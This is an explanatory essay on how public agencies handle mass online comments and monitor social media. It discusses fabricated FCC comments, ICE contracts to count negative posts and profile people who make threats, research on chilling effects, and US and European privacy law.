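An agency can limit how much each account counts. This stops one angry resident from outweighing fifty others, but it would have done little in 2017, when the fabricators used a different name for almost every comment. Giving less weight to new accounts makes fabrication slower and more expensive, but it also discounts anyone who opened an account to report that their water had stopped.

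Checking for copied text is easy and catches careless fake campaigns, but it can also shut out real ones. The campaign group Free Press objected in 2021 when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, drafted guidance on mass comments. It argued that agencies must not treat public comments like fraud, and that mass participation matters especially to communities of colour. The final recommendation was a sensible compromise under which agencies should welcome identical comments as one comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

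The same method works for social media posts. If 400 households in Sham Shui Po post the same message written by a tenants' group, the department can file the message once, record the count, and try to find out how many of the 400 are real.

An agency can check whether commenters are real by contacting them or requiring them to log in, and it can block simple programs with a puzzle such as reCAPTCHA. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that James also recommended that agencies hold advocacy groups and their contractors responsible for what they submit, and that groups obtain each person's consent first. Because LCX fabricated records of consent as well, someone also has to call a sample of the people listed. These measures are of little use for posts on a network the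 agency doesn't run, because it can't set login requirements there.

An agency can check whether a physical problem exists without knowing who reported it. If 300 posts report a burst pipe on Nam Cheong Street, one visit or pressure-sensor reading will show whether the pipe has burst, regardless of how many of the writers are real people. Checking takes more work if someone invents 300 different leaks, so the department would want to check its sensors and telephone a few caretakers before sending crews.

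An agency can't send a crew to check whether residents want a fee on gas heaters. The South Coast district could have tested some of the claims in the emails, such as what a new appliance costs to install, without knowing who had made them. To learn how many residents opposed the fee, it could have surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen adults, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if enough of them answered. A survey takes weeks and costs far more than counting emails, but nobody can add 20,000 answers to it, because the agency chooses whom to ask.

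People may reasonably hesitate to complain about the police or a welfare office if stricter identity checks require them to prove who they are first. These checks, like counting each person once, also leave the agency with records it could use to watch its critics.

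## The US immigration agency's plan to track negative posts about itself

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports migrants, has asked contractors to count negative posts about it and to identify people whose posts seem threatening. ICE describes this as a way to protect its staff. This work is separate from another ICE plan, which would have analysts searching social media day and night for people to arrest.

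### What ICE asked for and what it bought

ICE has paid for threat monitoring since the first Trump administration. In March 2020 it hired Barbaricum, a Washington contractor, which held the contract until September 2025 and received about $6.0 million, according to HigherGov's procurement page *Definitive Contract 70CMSW20C00000001*. The hours listed for each year equal the work of two to four full-time employees. A team that small could read only a tiny part of what Americans write about ICE, so software must have done nearly all the selecting.

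Early in 2025, ICE sought a successor. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) points out that the new request was nearly identical to the one from 2020. It still lists Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, among the sites to cover. ICE may therefore have copied some of the more startling demands from an old draft without ever getting what it asked for.

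In the request, ICE requires daily, weekly and monthly reports, even when there is nothing to report. The statistics should include the "total number of negative references to ICE" and, separately, the number of threats against its leaders, employees and facilities. The contractor must also label sentiment as positive, neutral or negative and track it over time.

A revised version from May 2025 names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and asks for daily summaries that flag negative references, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). ICE advertised the work to small businesses in June 2025, in a notice that SAM Daily's *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025) reproduces. On 22 September it gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, in an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years, or about $2.7 million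 a year, up from $1.1 million under Barbaricum. YAC News reports an average of 15 full-time staff. The Christian Science Monitor and an investigations lab at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the May 2025 version to wide attention in December 2026.

The round-the-clock plan came from the division that finds people to arrest. ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), an October draft, calls for 28 contract staff, 12 in Vermont and 16 at a California centre that never closes. They would search databases and social media for the addresses, vehicles and associates of particular people, with 30 minutes to develop a lead in the most urgent cases, such as terrorism. Their tasks do not include scoring sentiment or counting critics.

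| | Threat monitoring | Finding people to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| What ICE wants | Threats, sentiment and a count of negative references | The location of particular people |
| Who oversees it | Office of Professional Responsibility | Targeting Operations Division |
| Timing | Daily reports and immediate alerts about imminent threats | Analysts on duty at all hours |
| Stage | Under contract since 2020, with Amivero since September 2025 | Draft request, October 2025 |

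The October document was a request for information, which agencies use to find out what contractors could offer before deciding whether to buy. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* lists no later step. But the draft requires a plan for taking over from "the incumbent contractor", so a company was apparently already doing some of this work. Smith (2026) reports in *ICE Forecasts $100M Intelligence Analyst Support Requirement* that ICE expects to invite bids for a large analyst contract in December 2026, which may or may not be the same plan.

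ICE has also bought monitoring software. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes a five-year, $5.7 million contract for licences to Zignal Labs, a platform that the Pentagon also uses. Because the platform is a general tool, we can't tell from the contract which posts ICE searches for.

### Protecting staff and counting critics

ICE states in its request that threats against its leaders, staff and facilities had increased over the previous two years. It adds that many began online and that the activity had since expanded to physical attacks on ICE buildings and employees' homes. This is a legitimate reason to look for threats, and an agency can hardly investigate an anonymous one without trying to identify the writer.

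DHS has cited a 1,300% increase in assaults on officers and an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office. According to YAC News, DHS would not give the annual number of death threats behind the second figure. Without it, the increase could be from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* objects that the press release supported the figure with only four examples, at least one of them ambiguous.

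Even if the threats have grown as much as DHS says, that doesn't explain why ICE needs to count criticism. ICE could argue that a surge in hostile posts may come before an attack, much as posts about strikes in China increased before strikes, but a daily total without names would be enough to detect a surge.

The request is also vague about who counts as dangerous. ICE asks the contractor to look for a "proclivity for violence" in people who make threats, and for signs that they might carry them out. These signs include "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Someone who supports a large protest movement could fit that description if a few other members threw stones. ICE also asks for psychological profiles and, where the contractor can find them, a person's full name, address, employer and Social Security number.

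When searching social media, ICE's contractor may not enter restricted sites, contact the people who post, or assume a real person's online identity without consent. But the request calls for proprietary as well as public sources, and ICE wants to know which websites people visited before making a threat. Their public posts would rarely reveal this. ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025) argues that such safeguards often fail, and cites ICE's purchases of data from brokers to avoid warrant requirements.

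How officials have used the results matters more than the wording of the request. YAC News, drawing partly on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Office of Professional Responsibility coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics, and that its agents tracked some critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, said she had seen rude remarks but "nothing that comes close to true threats".

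In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, who was working at a polling station, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). The agents brought a written warning about a post naming the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked Gonyea to delete the post and sign the warning, and Gonyea refused. DHS later alleged that Gonyea had published the agent's home address, which Gonyea denies. Prosecutors have reportedly brought no charges, and Gonyea has requested the evidence behind the warning.

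If Gonyea did publish the address, ICE had a reasonable concern about the agent's safety, but if the post only named the agent, two federal agents asked someone to delete lawful speech. DHS denies that it tries to suppress free speech or conducts mass surveillance. A few disputed cases can't show how often agents visit people over lawful posts. ICE could answer that question by publishing how many people its contractors identify and how many of them are charged.

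### When a list of negative posts becomes a list of critics

The Office of Professional Responsibility also investigates misconduct by ICE employees. Suppose someone posts, "ICE agents broke my uncle's wrist outside the courthouse on Alder Street at nine this morning, and nobody will tell us where he is." A classifier would label the post negative. The office could respond to the same label by investigating the accusation, or by adding the post to the day's negative references and looking up its author.

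Four choices determine which of these uses a system serves.

| | Complaint handling | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Staff keep a name only if they need to contact the writer | Staff link the account to a real person |
| Who receives the posts | The unit that can solve the problem | A security or police unit |
| What follows | A repair, an inquiry or a reply | A profile, a visit or a charge |
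| Storage | Until the case is closed | Long enough to compare a person's old and new posts |

A report about a burst pipe can easily leave out names, but an investigator would need to speak to the nephew about the broken wrist. The office could reply with a link to a complaint form, as Chicago's health department did with diners, and let him decide whether to identify himself. It would also have to keep his answers away from the staff who look for threats, or he would be giving his name and address to the office that collects information on ICE's critics.

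Most of what ICE wants to know about the people it flags, such as their relatives or criminal history, is not needed to handle complaints. ICE's request also sets no fixed number of days for storing the data, leaving the period to federal records rules. Under the October draft, the contractor may not keep data about individuals anywhere outside ICE's network once the analysis is finished, but ICE itself can keep it. The Dutch statistics office avoided most of these problems by importing only daily counts and frequent words, which nobody could use to compile a file on a person.

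Mistakes also do more harm in surveillance than at a repair desk, where a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time. A false alarm here could lead a contractor to look up a critic's home address. Serious threats are rare, so most flags would be false alarms, as in a search for railway complaints among all public posts. If 100 of a million negative posts about ICE were serious threats, and software caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other posts, about 11 of every 12 flags would be false alarms. A person should therefore read each flagged post, with its context, before anyone tries to identify the writer.

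### Whether people post less when they feel watched

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, told the Monitor that ICE's arrangement "chills First Amendment-protected speech", according to YAC News. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear the consequences. It is hard to measure because researchers can't count the posts people decided not to write.

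*Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) tested whether government monitoring makes people less willing to speak online. Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Among those who had read the reminder, people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them were less willing to speak. This effect was concentrated among people who considered the surveillance justified. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and a reminder on a screen is much milder than a visit from two agents.

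In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied real behaviour, though he looked at reading, not posting. He tracked monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles for 32 months. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, views fell by a fifth or more. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have exaggerated the fall by temporarily increasing interest in such articles. But if people avoided even encyclopedia pages they could read without anyone they knew finding out, some would probably hesitate to criticise a police agency under their own names.

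Evidence from people who feel directly threatened is more relevant, though less rigorous. In October 2025 three American unions sued DHS and the State Department over searches of noncitizens' posts for political views. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions, more than 60% of surveyed United Auto Workers members who knew about the programme had changed how they used social media. Among noncitizens, more than 80% had. Members reported their own behaviour to a union that was preparing a lawsuit, and worried members may have been more likely to respond.

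Punishing critics can also produce more criticism. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017 for *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020). Well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for their posts criticised it less after their release, but their followers criticised it more. Such arrests drew public attention to the critics. A contractor who quietly compiles profiles creates no comparable publicity, so a backlash seems less likely until journalists report on the monitoring.

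Any of these reactions would distort the sentiment ICE wants to measure. Suppose 1,000 people would normally each post once about an agency, 200 of them positively, 600 negatively and 200 neutrally. If 40% of the critics stop posting, 360 negative posts remain.

Before: (200 − 600) / 1,000 = −0.40

After: (200 − 360) / 760 = −0.21

The agency's score has improved by almost half, although nobody has changed their mind. Its managers could easily conclude that the public now likes the agency more. If the monitoring instead provoked a backlash, they might conclude that the agency's work had got worse.

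Fear would also affect which grievances are visible. Noncitizens and the families of detainees have the most direct experience of ICE and the most to lose by writing about it. If they stop posting, the remaining critics will mostly be people who know the agency from the news. Those who still post may leave out the time, the street and their connection to the victim, because these details could identify the writer. Investigators need those details, so the remaining posts would be less useful as complaints even if there were almost as many of them.

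### What American law restricts

The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, including rude and hostile criticism, but not true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. An agency therefore has a sound legal basis for investigating such threats, but not for punishing people over negative posts.

Monitoring that has not yet led to punishment is much harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the army's collection of information on civilians' political activities, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. Someone who received a written warning from two agents has a much better chance of meeting that test than someone who simply stopped posting, although the second person's silence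 may be the harm that critics of monitoring fear.

Critics can show a specific harm by pointing to an attempt to identify them. WPS News' *ICE Social Media Surveillance Raises First Amendment Concerns* (2026) reports that federal authorities face a lawsuit over efforts to identify anonymous critics. DHS says its subpoenas came from investigations into threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). A court would have to examine the posts to decide whether that is true.

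The Privacy Act of 1974 also generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. ICE would presumably invoke the exception for records relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. It would have a strong case for keeping a death threat on file, but a much weaker one for a sarcastic post about its director. The rule would not restrict a daily total of negative posts, because that would not be a record about any individual.

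### European privacy law and Dutch municipalities

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public posts that relate to an identifiable person. A public body that collects them needs a legal basis, usually a task assigned to it by law. It must have a specific purpose, collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. It must normally tell people that it has their data unless, for instance, this would take disproportionate effort. Political opinions have extra protection, which is weaker when people have clearly made them public themselves. Police investigating crimes follow a separate EU directive. By contrast, according to YAC News, people receive no direct notice under ICE's August 2025 privacy rules and can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who sees their posts.

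Dutch municipalities had to follow the GDPR when they began looking online for signs of riots and unannounced protests. In *Black box van gemeentelijke online monitoring*, Willem Bantema, Saskia Westers and colleagues (2021) concluded that Dutch mayors' general responsibility for public order is too weak a legal basis for monitoring that intrudes on people's privacy more than slightly. They also found that many officials did not know which rules applied to them, and that some used fake accounts to follow residents.

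An official without clear rules has to decide alone whether to join a closed group, save a screenshot or keep following an organiser after the protest ends. Different officials will make different choices, and if nobody records those choices, a supervisor can't check what the municipality collected. Residents also have a legal right to see their data and, in some cases, have it deleted, but they can hardly use that right if they don't know the municipality is watching.

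A municipality rarely needs to follow anyone to estimate how large a protest will be. An official can read the public announcement and note the time and expected turnout without recording names. If the municipality suspects that someone is planning violence, it can pass the information to the police. Dutch police generally need a public prosecutor's order to observe a suspect systematically, but in practice a municipal official with a fake account may not need anyone's permission.
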